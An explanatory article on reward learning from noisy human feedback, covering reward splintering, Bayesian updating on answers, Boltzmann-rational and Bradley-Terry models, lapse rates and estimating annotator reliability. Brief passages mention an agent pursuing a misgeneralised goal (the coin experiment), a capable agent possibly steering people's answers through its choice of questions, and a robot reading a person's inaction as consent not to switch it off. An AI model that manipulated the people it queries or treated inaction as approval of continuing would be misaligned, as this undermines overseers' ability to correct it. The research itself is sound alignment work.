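# How an agent should learn a reward from noisy, contradictory and undecided human answers

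## Asking people which reward is meant

Reward learning is a family of AI methods for inferring what a machine should aim at from what people do, choose or say. A programmer can write down the goal of chess in a few lines, but nobody has managed this for "be helpful" or "make people happy", so researchers have the machine infer the goal from examples and human judgments. Often several goals fit the examples equally well, and the machine can ask people which one they meant. People make mistakes, contradict themselves, disagree with each other or say they cannot decide, so the goal the machine ends up pursuing depends on how it interprets these answers.

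A reward function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes it as r: O → ℝ, where O is the set of outcomes and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The true reward function expresses what the designer wants. An agent, meaning any system that acts in pursuit of a goal, has no direct access to it and optimises a stand-in, the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, gets its proxy from the choices of annotators, people whom a developer pays or recruits to pick the better of two outputs. The developer fits a neural network that predicts these choices and infers a reward from it, which produces a reward model.

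### Several rewards for one set of data

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a simple example of how the inference can go wrong. An agent's job is to make people happy, and it deals with them one at a time. After each meeting, the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or a button for disappointment, which gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0 respectively. Later the agent starts to notice smiles. It checks its old data and finds that the people who clicked "happy" were almost exactly the people who smiled.

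Suppose clicks on "happy" and smiles match exactly in the training data. A reward for clicks and a reward for smiles then give the same number in every case the agent has seen, so further study of that data can't separate them. New cases can separate them, such as when someone in a hurry smiles but leaves before reaching the survey, or someone bored clicks "happy" at random. Reward functions that fit the training data but differ in new situations are called candidate rewards, and reward disambiguation means finding out which candidate people meant.

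Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering. Most labels, such as "happiness", stand for a set of features that usually occur together. The model splinters when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer clearly applies. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to measure and reliably came with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and have the patient walking the next day, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

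Reward splintering occurs when a reward depends on splintered features, and several ways of extending it agree on the training data but give very different rewards elsewhere. A splintered feature does not always splinter the reward. As long as smiles and clicks continue to occur together, an agent that maximises one also gets the other.

Agents have made this mistake in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had led to the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can be impossible to tell apart by behaviour during training and still lead to different behaviour outside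 it.

Reward models for language have the same problem. In the experiments of *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models performed about equally well on familiar data but diverged on a new kind of data. Models from different pretraining runs (the first, long stage of training on text) agreed less than models that shared one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports substantial disagreement even among ten models that shared the same preference data and the same frozen base, so that training changed only the part that outputs the score. On four test sets, the variance of the scores averaged above 4. Some of that variance may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores can raise it without changing any ranking.

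Differences in ranking are harder to dismiss. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Given a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings, and the difference reappeared and was hard to remove through training. The two base models extended the same annotators' choices differently to a question that those choices presumably did not settle.

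### Armstrong's test and his two remedies

An agent should not stop to ask about every conceivable difference between candidates, so it needs some way of telling when the differences matter. Armstrong proposes a measure. It begins by giving each candidate r a weight for how well it fits:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

Here R is the reward on the training data, d(r, R) is the distance between r and R on that data, and c(r) is the complexity of r. Simple candidates that match the data get the most weight. Next, let m(r) be the highest expected reward, as r counts it, that the agent could achieve if it set out to maximise r alone. The measure of splintering is

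Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term uses a separate policy (a rule for acting) for each candidate, while the second uses a single policy for the weighted mix of all of them. A single policy can never do better than a separate best policy for each candidate, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero when some policy is best for every candidate. When the difference passes a threshold, the agent concludes that its reward has splintered.

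The happy-people agent illustrates the measure. Clicks and smiles fit the data equally well, and if they are also equally simple, each gets a weight of ½ after scaling. Suppose the agent can produce only a click without a smile or a smile without a click. A separate policy for each candidate would earn a total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Any single policy earns ½, because whatever it gains under one candidate it loses under the other, so the measure is ½. If the agent can also leave people both smiling and clicking, one policy earns the full reward under both candidates and the measure drops to zero, even though the candidates still differ just as much over the bored clicker. The measure therefore detects conflicts only among the things the agent can do.

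Asking also depends heavily on which candidates are on the list. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong says that people see exactly two candidates in such a case because they have judged which features are important. His example is a set of pictures that each show a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is a feature that would sort the pictures just as well. Further unlabelled pictures help narrow the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one, then top digit versus bottom digit is a distinction worth considering. He thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is most of the difficulty. This counts against his own example of clicks and smiles, because the designers presumably cared about the happiness behind them rather than either one,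 and no answer to a question about clicks and smiles will find a candidate that the agent never generated.

Once the agent has detected splintering, Armstrong offers it two things to do. It can become cautious, and it can ask for advice.

A cautious agent pursues a mix of the candidate rewards so that none is neglected. One version adds the logarithms of the rewards instead of the rewards themselves. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between clicks and smiles, and each unit yields one unit of reward. Plain addition makes every split equally good. Adding logarithms makes the even split best, because it ranks splits by the product of the two rewards, and 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 1. This works when the agent can partly satisfy both candidates. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a case where it can't, in which one candidate always rewards a high bank balance and the other rewards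 a low one after some arbitrary date. Armstrong agreed that mixing does not really work for directly opposed values and called the conservative mix a placeholder. For the bank balance, he said an agent should set aside a reversal for which it has no evidence. That seems right for arbitrary dates, but it doesn't help with clicks and smiles, where the evidence supports both candidates equally. If the only options are a click without a smile and a smile without a click, each gets zero from one of the candidates, and the cautious rule gives no reason to prefer either.

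Armstrong thinks the agent should ideally ask people the question that best separates candidate rewards that fit the data well and are hard to maximise together. He regards asking as a "practical stopgap" for current systems, partly because a capable agent could steer the answers by its choice of questions. He also expects that some ambiguities will never be resolved.

Evidence supports asking people which reward they mean as a stopgap. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a nearby laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or keeping the cup level may have taken all their attention. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of two numbers, how much the person values the distance and how closely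 they attended to it, so a zero for either gives the same behaviour. The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then states in plain language which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot arm, this method recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking random questions or collecting data passively.

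### What an answer does to the odds

Merker and colleagues' robot asks for demonstrations. A simpler kind of query, meaning any question an agent puts to a person, offers two outcomes and asks which is better. The happy-people agent can build one from the cases where its candidates disagree:

| Outcome | What happens | Reward under "click" | Reward under "smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The person clicks "I'm happy" without smiling | 1 | 0 |
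| B | The person smiles and leaves without clicking | 0 | 1 |

The training data support both candidates equally, so each starts with probability one half. The agent asks someone, "Which of these two outcomes is better?", and they answer "A". How much should the agent raise its probability for "click"?

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

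P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, P(h | e) is its probability afterwards, and P(e | h), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. With two candidates it is easier to work with their ratio, since P(e) then cancels. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log [P(click | e) / P(smile | e)] = log [P(click) / P(smile)] + log [P(e | click) / P(e | smile)]

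The left-hand side is the log-odds after the answer, which equals the log-odds before the answer plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this addition with a traveller who does not know which of two friends, Andrew or Betty, will be at the airport. The car outside is blue, which is twice as likely if Andrew is driving. It honks, which is four times as likely if Betty is driving, and it has arrived before the traveller, which is twice as likely with Betty. In base-2 logarithms, whose unit is the bit, the evidence for Betty is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 bits. Starting from even odds, this makes the odds 4 to 1 for Betty, or a probability of 80%.

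The sum is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given who is driving. The same condition applies to answers to queries. Ten annotators who all misunderstood the word "better" in the same way provide much less evidence than ten who interpreted it independently.

The agent starts at even odds, or 0 bits. To update on the answer "A", it needs P("A" | click) and P("A" | smile), but neither candidate reward specifies these probabilities. The click candidate gives A a higher reward than B, but doesn't specify how likely a tired person using a mouse is to answer "A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a medical example of the same problem, in which a blood test can count for or against a disease only given an assumption about how the disease affects the blood. For an agent that asks about rewards, the assumption is a model of how people answer.

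What the agent learns from an answer depends on its model of how people answer. Suppose people pick the outcome with the higher true reward 80% of the time. Then "A" is four times as likely under "click" as under "smile", so the agent gains 2 bits of evidence and the probability of "click" rises from 50% to 80%. A second, independent "A" would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%, whereas a "B" would return them to even. If people answer by tossing a coin, "A" is equally likely under both rewards and the agent learns nothing. If a confusing layout leads 80% of people to press the button they did not intend, "A" is evidence for "smile". If the agent assumes that people never err, a single "A" makes it certain of "click", and it then gives zero probability to anyone answering "B". If the next person does answer "B", updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The most widely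 used model avoids this by making the better option more likely while always giving the worse one some probability.

Real answers will be hard for any such model to handle. Someone who cares about smiles may press "A" by mistake. Someone else may say "A" on Monday and "B" on Thursday, with nothing changed in between. Others may abstain, which here means giving any answer that doesn't rank the options, such as "about equal", "cannot say" or "flip a coin". In a group of ten, six people may say "A" and four "B", all of them quite sure. The agent needs a likelihood for each of these cases, which requires assumptions about how such answers arise.

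Contradictory and undecided answers may have several causes. People may have a definite preference but sometimes fail to report it because of random error. They may misjudge the same kind of outcome in the same direction, until the agent learns to correct for it. They may waver or abstain because A and B are too close in value to tell apart reliably. There may be no fact about whether "make people happy" meant clicks or smiles once the two no longer go together, in which case nobody is making a mistake. Or people may have no preference and answer only because somebody asked.

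## Odd answers as random error

The simplest explanation for contradictory answers is that each person has a definite reward in mind and sometimes misreports it. Each answer is then a noisy reading of that reward, like the weight an imprecise kitchen scale shows for a bag of flour. A cook can average several weighings, and an agent can do something similar with answers if it knows roughly how the errors arise.

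Everyone makes mistakes, so any account of human answers needs some random error, and that error can explain a lot of disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers on a text-summarising project agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Random error alone could produce this figure. If the researchers all shared one reward and each independently picked the better summary 84% of the time, two of them would both be right on 70.6% of comparisons and both wrong on 2.6%, which adds up to about 73%. Differences in values could also produce it, so the figure shows only that random error is a possible explanation. On the same project, leaving out low-confidence answers generally did not improve the reward model, which makes sense if hesitant answers are still weak evidence.

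### The Boltzmann-rational model

To use noisy answers, an agent needs a rule for how often people err. The most common one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people pick better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here C is the set of options, c is the option the person picks, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

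With two options, the formula simplifies to

P("A") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

The scaled gap is the reward gap multiplied by β. At a scaled gap of 0, people pick each option half the time. They pick the better one 73% of the time at a scaled gap of 1, 88% at 2, 95% at 3 and 99.75% at 6. An agent can learn only the scaled gap from answers alone, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Estimating β itself requires outside information.

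### Where the formula comes from

Many other formulas also make errors rarer as the gap grows. One argument for this one starts from errors in how people perceive value. Suppose a person perceives each option's scaled reward plus a random error, and picks whichever looks better. They answer "A" when

β r(A) + ε_A > β r(B) + ε_B

which is the same as saying that ε_B − ε_A is smaller than the scaled gap. Now suppose each error is an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, and the probability that a logistic variable falls below t is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Putting the scaled gap in place of t gives the Bradley-Terry model. With more than two options, Gumbel errors give the full Boltzmann formula.

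The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927 with normally distributed errors, and its curve has much the same shape. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) says the logistic curve is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing it, but they don't show that human errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

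In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce offered a different kind of support for the Boltzmann formula. His axiom of choice requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The formula meets this condition because dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves only the two rewards. The axiom becomes a problem when some options are nearly identical. Suppose a robot can pass a laptop by one path on the left or by 99 almost identical paths on the right, and all 100 are equally good. The formula predicts that a person demonstrating the task will go right 99% of the time, although the person may see only two options, left and right. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative in which the person first picks a feature, such as the side, and then a path that has it. Its designers found in experiments that it captured human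 feedback better than the standard model. The problem does not arise when a query offers two clearly different outcomes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula without assuming anything about perception. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Their satisficing person gets the best available reward minus an average shortfall, ε:

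Σ p(c) r(c) = max r(c) − ε

With more than two options, many different probability distributions satisfy this equation. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is the most spread-out distribution with that average. Any other choice would build in information about the person that the observer doesn't have. Adding the constraint to the entropy with a multiplier β and setting the derivative to zero gives log p(c) = β r(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. As the shortfall shrinks to zero, β grows without limit. A person whose shortfall equals that of a random chooser has β = 0, and a larger shortfall gives a negative β.

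This derivation explains what an observer with limited information should assume, but people may choose in some other way. Using one β for every question is an extra assumption that the derivation doesn't justify. If a person's average shortfall is 0.12 and the reward gap is 1, they must pick the worse option 12% of the time, which corresponds to β = 2. If the gap is 3, the same shortfall means picking the worse option 4% of the time, and β drops to about 1.1. Keeping β at 2 would put that error rate at 0.25%. A constant β therefore makes mistakes on easy questions, where the gap is large, far rarer than a constant shortfall would.

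### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to behaviour other than answers. They argue that many kinds of behaviour are choices from a set of options, even when nobody presented the options. To learn from a behaviour, the agent needs to know what else the person could have done and which trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) each option stands for.

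| Behaviour | Options | What the agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two trajectories | The two on display | Those two trajectories |
| Demonstrating a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The demonstration and all the alternatives |
| Pushing a robot arm to correct it | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit each push |
| Switching a robot off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot and carrying on as planned |

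Switching a robot off can be treated as an answer to a two-option query. The person preferred "stop here" to "carry on", so the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that choice under each candidate reward. If the person's behaviours are independent given the reward, the agent can multiply their probabilities to learn from several at once, such as a demonstration, two corrections and a press of the off switch.

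The most attractive feature of the noise view is that one formula turns almost anything people do into evidence. But an agent can easily be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. A robot that assumes someone chose not to switch it off will take their inaction as approval, even if they didn't know where the off switch was. Research that Kaufmann and colleagues review found that the damage from such mistakes ranges from none to severe, depending on the kind of mistake.

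In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues also found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly at the start, while comparisons were better for fine-tuning it later. They treated every demonstration and comparison in this experiment as free of error, so the result supports combining kinds of feedback but doesn't test the noise model.

### How contradictory answers cancel

The happy-people agent can now update on the answer to its query, which compares a click without a smile (A) with a smile without a click (B). The reward gap between A and B is 1 if "click" is the right candidate and −1 if "smile" is. With β = 2, people answer "A" 88% of the time if "click" is right and 12% of the time if "smile" is.

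An "A" is therefore about 7.4 times as likely under "click". In natural logarithms, which are more convenient here than bits, an "A" adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of "click", the same as the scaled gap, and a "B" subtracts 2.

| Answers so far | Log-odds for "click" | Probability of "click" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 2 | 0.88 |
| A, A | 4 | 0.98 |
| A, A, B | 2 | 0.88 |

The "B" cancels one of the "A"s, and the agent continues as if it had received a single "A". Only the lead of one answer over the other matters, not the order of the answers. If six people out of ten say "A" and four say "B", the lead is two and the probability of "click" is 0.98. A split of 51 to 49 gives the same probability, even though neither candidate predicts a split so close to even.

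Opposing answers cancel exactly only if the people giving them are equally reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes models that give each annotator a separate β. If the person who answered "B" had a β of 4 instead of 2, their answer would subtract 4 and bring the agent back to even odds.

The answers must also be independent, which depends on where the randomness comes from. In Sun and colleagues' reading of the model, each annotator has a fixed personal bias for or against each response and always gives the same answer to the same question. The randomness comes from which annotator the developer asks. If they are right, asking the same person again adds no evidence, and the second "A" in the table counts only if it comes from someone else. If people's perceptions vary from moment to moment, a repeated answer does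 count. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same in both cases, so an agent that knows only the formula can't tell how much evidence a repeated answer adds.

### What errors reveal

Errors also carry information that perfect answers lack. Suppose an agent has to rank three outcomes, X, Y and Z. If people never err, they all prefer X to Y and Y to Z. The agent then learns the order but not how strongly people prefer one outcome to the next, so it can't tell whether a guaranteed Y is better than a coin flip between X and Z.

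Now suppose people answer with Boltzmann errors. They prefer X to Y 88% of the time and Y to Z 73% of the time, which gives scaled gaps of 2 and 1. If Z is worth 0, then Y is worth 1 and X is worth 3. The coin flip between X and Z is worth 1.5 on average, so it beats a guaranteed Y, which is worth 1. The model also predicts that people will prefer X to Z about 95% of the time, which the agent can check.

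In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless comparisons do. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data, since the agent must learn how often people choose each option in every pair. For example, if people get one pair right 88% of the time and another 99.75% of the time, the second pair's gap is three times the first's under Boltzmann noise, but only 2.4 times under Thurstone's normally distributed errors. To learn the relative sizes of gaps without relying on the shape of the errors, an agent can ask people directly about gambles, such as whether they would take a guaranteed Y over the coin flip. Skalse and colleagues show that even error-free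 answers to such questions reveal relative sizes.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its job is to identify the better one. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of ten finished essays, but not for an agent that faces uncertain outcomes or weighs several candidate rewards, as the happy-people agent does. It isn't quite enough for ordinary RLHF either, because the developer penalises the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. How far the model should move to produce a better response depends on how much better that response is.

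The need for sizes also affects which questions the agent should ask. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons with nearly certain outcomes add little to an estimate of the reward, since it takes thousands of answers to tell an error rate of 0.25% from one of 0.1%. But an agent deciding between clicks and smiles should ask a question for which the two candidates predict opposite answers, each with near certainty, because a single answer then greatly shifts the odds between them.

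### When a fixed share of answers is random

Such large shifts are dangerous if people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They used the Bradley-Terry model with one change, which was to assume a 10% chance that the person answers completely at random. Their reason was that people have a constant chance of error that doesn't vanish even when the reward gap is extreme. The probability of an "A" becomes

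P("A") = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

When 10% of answers are random, half of those are right by luck, so people give the wrong answer 5% of the time on the easiest questions. The probability of any answer stays between 5% and 95%, and a single answer can shift the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 19 (95/5). The plain Boltzmann model has no such limit. The table shows how far one answer shifts the odds when two candidates predict equal and opposite gaps.

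| Scaled gap | Shift under Boltzmann | Shift with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Very large | No limit | 19 to 1 |

The two models differ sharply on easy questions and barely on hard ones. Suppose someone who cares about clicks hits the wrong button on a question with a scaled gap of 6. Under the Boltzmann model, the slip multiplies the odds in favour of "smile" by about 400, and the agent needs three correct answers at a scaled gap of 2 to undo this. If the model instead assumes that 10% of answers are random, the slip multiplies the odds by 18, and two correct answers at a scaled gap of 2 more than undo it.

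Slips also distort the Boltzmann model's estimates of gap sizes. If people get an easy question wrong 5% of the time through carelessness, the model attributes those errors to the options being fairly close. It estimates a scaled gap of about 2.9, however large the true gap is.

Researchers who measure perception have long dealt with the same problem. A volunteer asked which of two intervals contained a flash will sometimes answer wrongly even when the flash is bright. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* lists inattention, blinks and finger errors as causes, and puts the rate of such responses at under 5%. Christiano and colleagues' assumption implies that about 5% of answers to easy questions are wrong. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that researchers can't identify individual lapses in the data, but can estimate how common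 they are when the curve of accuracy against stimulus strength levels off below 100% correct. Fitting a lapse rate keeps these mistakes from badly distorting the other estimates.

The Boltzmann model therefore suits errors of judgement, such as when a person struggles to decide which of two similar essays is clearer. A fixed share of random answers suits accidents unrelated to the question, such as pressing the wrong key or looking away. Real annotators make both kinds of error, so there is good reason to combine the two models, as Christiano and colleagues did. With the combined model, however, the agent learns less from careful answers to easy questions, because it can't tell them from lucky guesses. Neither model handles mistakes that many people make in the same direction, since those add up instead of cancelling.

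Christiano and colleagues also compared human answers with error-free ones that a program generated from each task's true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful, except on one task where they did better because people were told to favour a robot that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often matched a program that gave 40% fewer answers. Human error in these tasks mostly meant that the agent needed more answers, as the noise view predicts. But every task had a definite reward, so the results can't show whether the view holds when it is unclear what people want. The researchers also tested their method with several parts removed one at a time, but they didn't test it without the 10% assumption.

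### What developers use today

Current RLHF mostly uses the plain Bradley-Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most common kind of reward model and as a useful approximation of human preferences. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The standard version has no separate β, because the network can scale its scores to fit the data. It also makes no allowance for random answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same assumption. Liu and colleagues show that it amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model with the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward.

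Contradictory answers rarely concern the same pair of responses. Sun and colleagues note that each response usually appears in only one comparison. By contrast, a public leaderboard that uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank 130 language models had more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model therefore has to use answers about similar responses to correct errors, so two contradictory answers cancel only to the extent that the network treats the two pairs as alike.

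Leaving out the random share makes training more sensitive to slips. With the standard loss, each answer pulls on the scores with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model gave it. An accidental click that contradicts a scaled gap of 6 therefore pulls at 99.75% of full strength, far harder than a correct answer to the same question. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, the pull drops to about 4%, because the model treats the click as a probable accident. Developers who use the standard loss rely on correct answers to similar questions to outweigh the slips.

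Simulations can make the standard model look safer than it is, because researchers often test reward-learning methods on simulated people who err as the Boltzmann model assumes. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), for example, describes simulated answers with β set so that about 95% match the true reward. Such a test can show that a method works when errors follow the Boltzmann model, but checking whether people's errors do follow it requires experiments with real people.

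## Errors with a pattern that must be learned

People make more mistakes on some tasks than on others. Someone steering a character through a maze against the clock will take wrong turns, but may easily tell which of two finished routes is better. Some people click through questions without reading them, and some questions mislead almost everyone. An agent that assumes the same noise level throughout will misread many answers. On this view, people still have a definite reward in mind, but the agent has to learn what kinds of mistakes they make before it can work out what that reward is.

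### Estimating β from questions with known answers

The simplest pattern to learn is how reliable people are at a given task, or β. Researchers often leave β at 1 or pick one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measure it instead. They give a person a made-up reward function, such as a number of points for each colour of tile on a board, and ask for feedback that serves this reward. The agent then chooses the β under which the person's choices are most probable:

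β̂ = arg max Σ log P(cᵢ | r′, β)

Here r′ is the made-up reward, cᵢ is the person's i-th choice, and β̂ is the estimate. If two options differ by one point and people pick the better one 88% of the time, β̂ is 2.

Ordinary answers can't determine β, because an agent can infer from them only β times the gap in reward. Someone who picks one outcome over another 88% of the time may be careful and see a small difference (β = 4, gap 0.5) or careless and see a large one (β = 1, gap 2). Calibration fixes the gap, leaving β as the only unknown. An agent can also fix the scale by convention, such as requiring each candidate reward's weight vector to have length 1. It can then compare β across candidates, but a low value may mean either that the person is careless or that they care little about the outcome.

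A β calibrated on practice questions carries over to real ones only if people are about equally reliable on both. They may not be, because the practice questions only require adding up points for coloured tiles, while a real question may require deciding whether a click matters more than a smile. Ghosal and colleagues use calibration to measure how much a good estimate of β helps, but they leave open how to get one when people can't be told which reward to use.

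### Why too much trust costs more than too little

Suppose the happy-people agent questions someone who cares about clicks but answers hastily, with a β of 0.5. This person chooses a click without a smile only 62% of the time. One wrong answer makes the agent 98% sure of "smile" if it assumes a β of 4, but only 62% sure if it assumes 0.5.

Now suppose the person is careful, with a β of 4, and the agent assumes 0.5. The agent needs eight correct answers to become 98% sure of "click", when one would be enough with the right β. Overestimating β can make the agent confident of the wrong reward, while underestimating it mostly makes it ask extra questions.

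Ghosal and colleagues support this asymmetry with three propositions. One is that if people never err, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other reward, whatever β the agent assumes. This is true for clicks and smiles, which differ only in which option they favour, but not in general, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If the true reward puts two options one point apart, a reward that puts them three points apart in the same order fits correct answers better at any β above zero. For two-option questions, it is still true that at any β above zero the true reward fits a correct answer better than any reward that ranks the options the other way round.

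Another proposition is that the agent becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. At β = 0, every candidate reward keeps its prior probability. As β grows without limit, the agent rules out every candidate under which the person's choice was not the best available. The remaining proposition is that if someone passes over an option that is better by Δ, the choice they made has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward. For a difference of one point, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and about 0.00005 at β = 10, so when β is high, a single mistake can lead the agent to nearly rule out the true reward.

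Simulations on a ten-by-ten board of coloured tiles showed the same asymmetry. Ghosal and colleagues scored each method by its regret, the reward the agent misses by acting on what it inferred. A regret of 0 means the agent did as well as if it had known the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than moving at random. When the simulated people were very noisy, an agent that fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1, and came close to one that knew the true β. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 raised regret only a little. It also made the estimates of the reward values less accurate, which matters only if the agent needs the sizes of the gaps between those values as well as their ranking.

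### Biases that a fitted β can and cannot absorb

Fitting β should help when people's errors follow the Boltzmann model exactly. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three kinds of people whose errors don't. Myopic people give too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias attend to the most intense moments and neglect the rest. Optimists overestimate the chance that things will turn out well. All three make random errors on top of their bias.

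For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the myopic people and for those with an extremal bias. With the two biases combined, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted one, and 0.05 for an agent that knew the exact biases. Fitting β therefore avoided much of the regret, even though it treats a systematic bias as random error. With a fitted β, the agent trusts the demonstrations less but doesn't learn in which direction they are wrong.

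Fitting β did not help with the optimists. An optimist who takes a slippery path towards a prize can look like someone who doesn't mind falling, and no value of β corrects that impression. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β for an optimist varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted on the practice rewards did not transfer well to the real one. When the bias was strong, no combination of reward and β described the behaviour well, and all the candidate rewards fit it about equally badly.

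An agent can also predict people's behavior well without learning their reward. The Boltzmann model fit extremely myopic people well, but it fit them about equally well under many different rewards, so the agent had little evidence about which reward was theirs.

Sometimes the agent can avoid a bias by asking for a different kind of feedback. Optimism distorts a demonstration because the person has to predict what each move will lead to, but it should not distort a comparison of two finished routes, which requires no prediction. Comparisons can also help when people's answers are noisy. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons gave the agent more information than demonstrations unless people were highly reliable. A person demonstrating a task has many ways to do something uninformative, and a well-chosen comparison removes most of them.

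The researchers then tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The character moved six steps a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each route spent on each colour. For each reward, the researchers fitted β on the person's feedback for the other four.

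| What the agent learned from | Did a fitted β beat β = 1? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Whichever kind of question it chose to ask | Yes | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so a better β could improve little. The study therefore supports fitting β more for difficult tasks and for deciding which kind of question to ask than for ordinary two-option queries. The sample was small, and each of the seven people contributed five of the 35 trials, so the trials are not fully independent. The researchers also told everyone what reward to work from, so the study can't show how people answer when they are unsure what they want.

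### Reliable and unreliable people

If the agent knows each person's β, it can choose whom to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable person is often more informative than the most reliable one. Suppose the agent knows that X is better than Y but not whether the gap is 1 or 3. Someone with a β of 4 picks Y 1.8% of the time if the gap is 1 and almost never if it is 3, so nearly every answer will be "X" in both cases. Someone with a β of 1 picks Y 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 5% if it is 3. If both gaps are equally likely beforehand, one answer from the less reliable person gives about eight times as much information about the gap.

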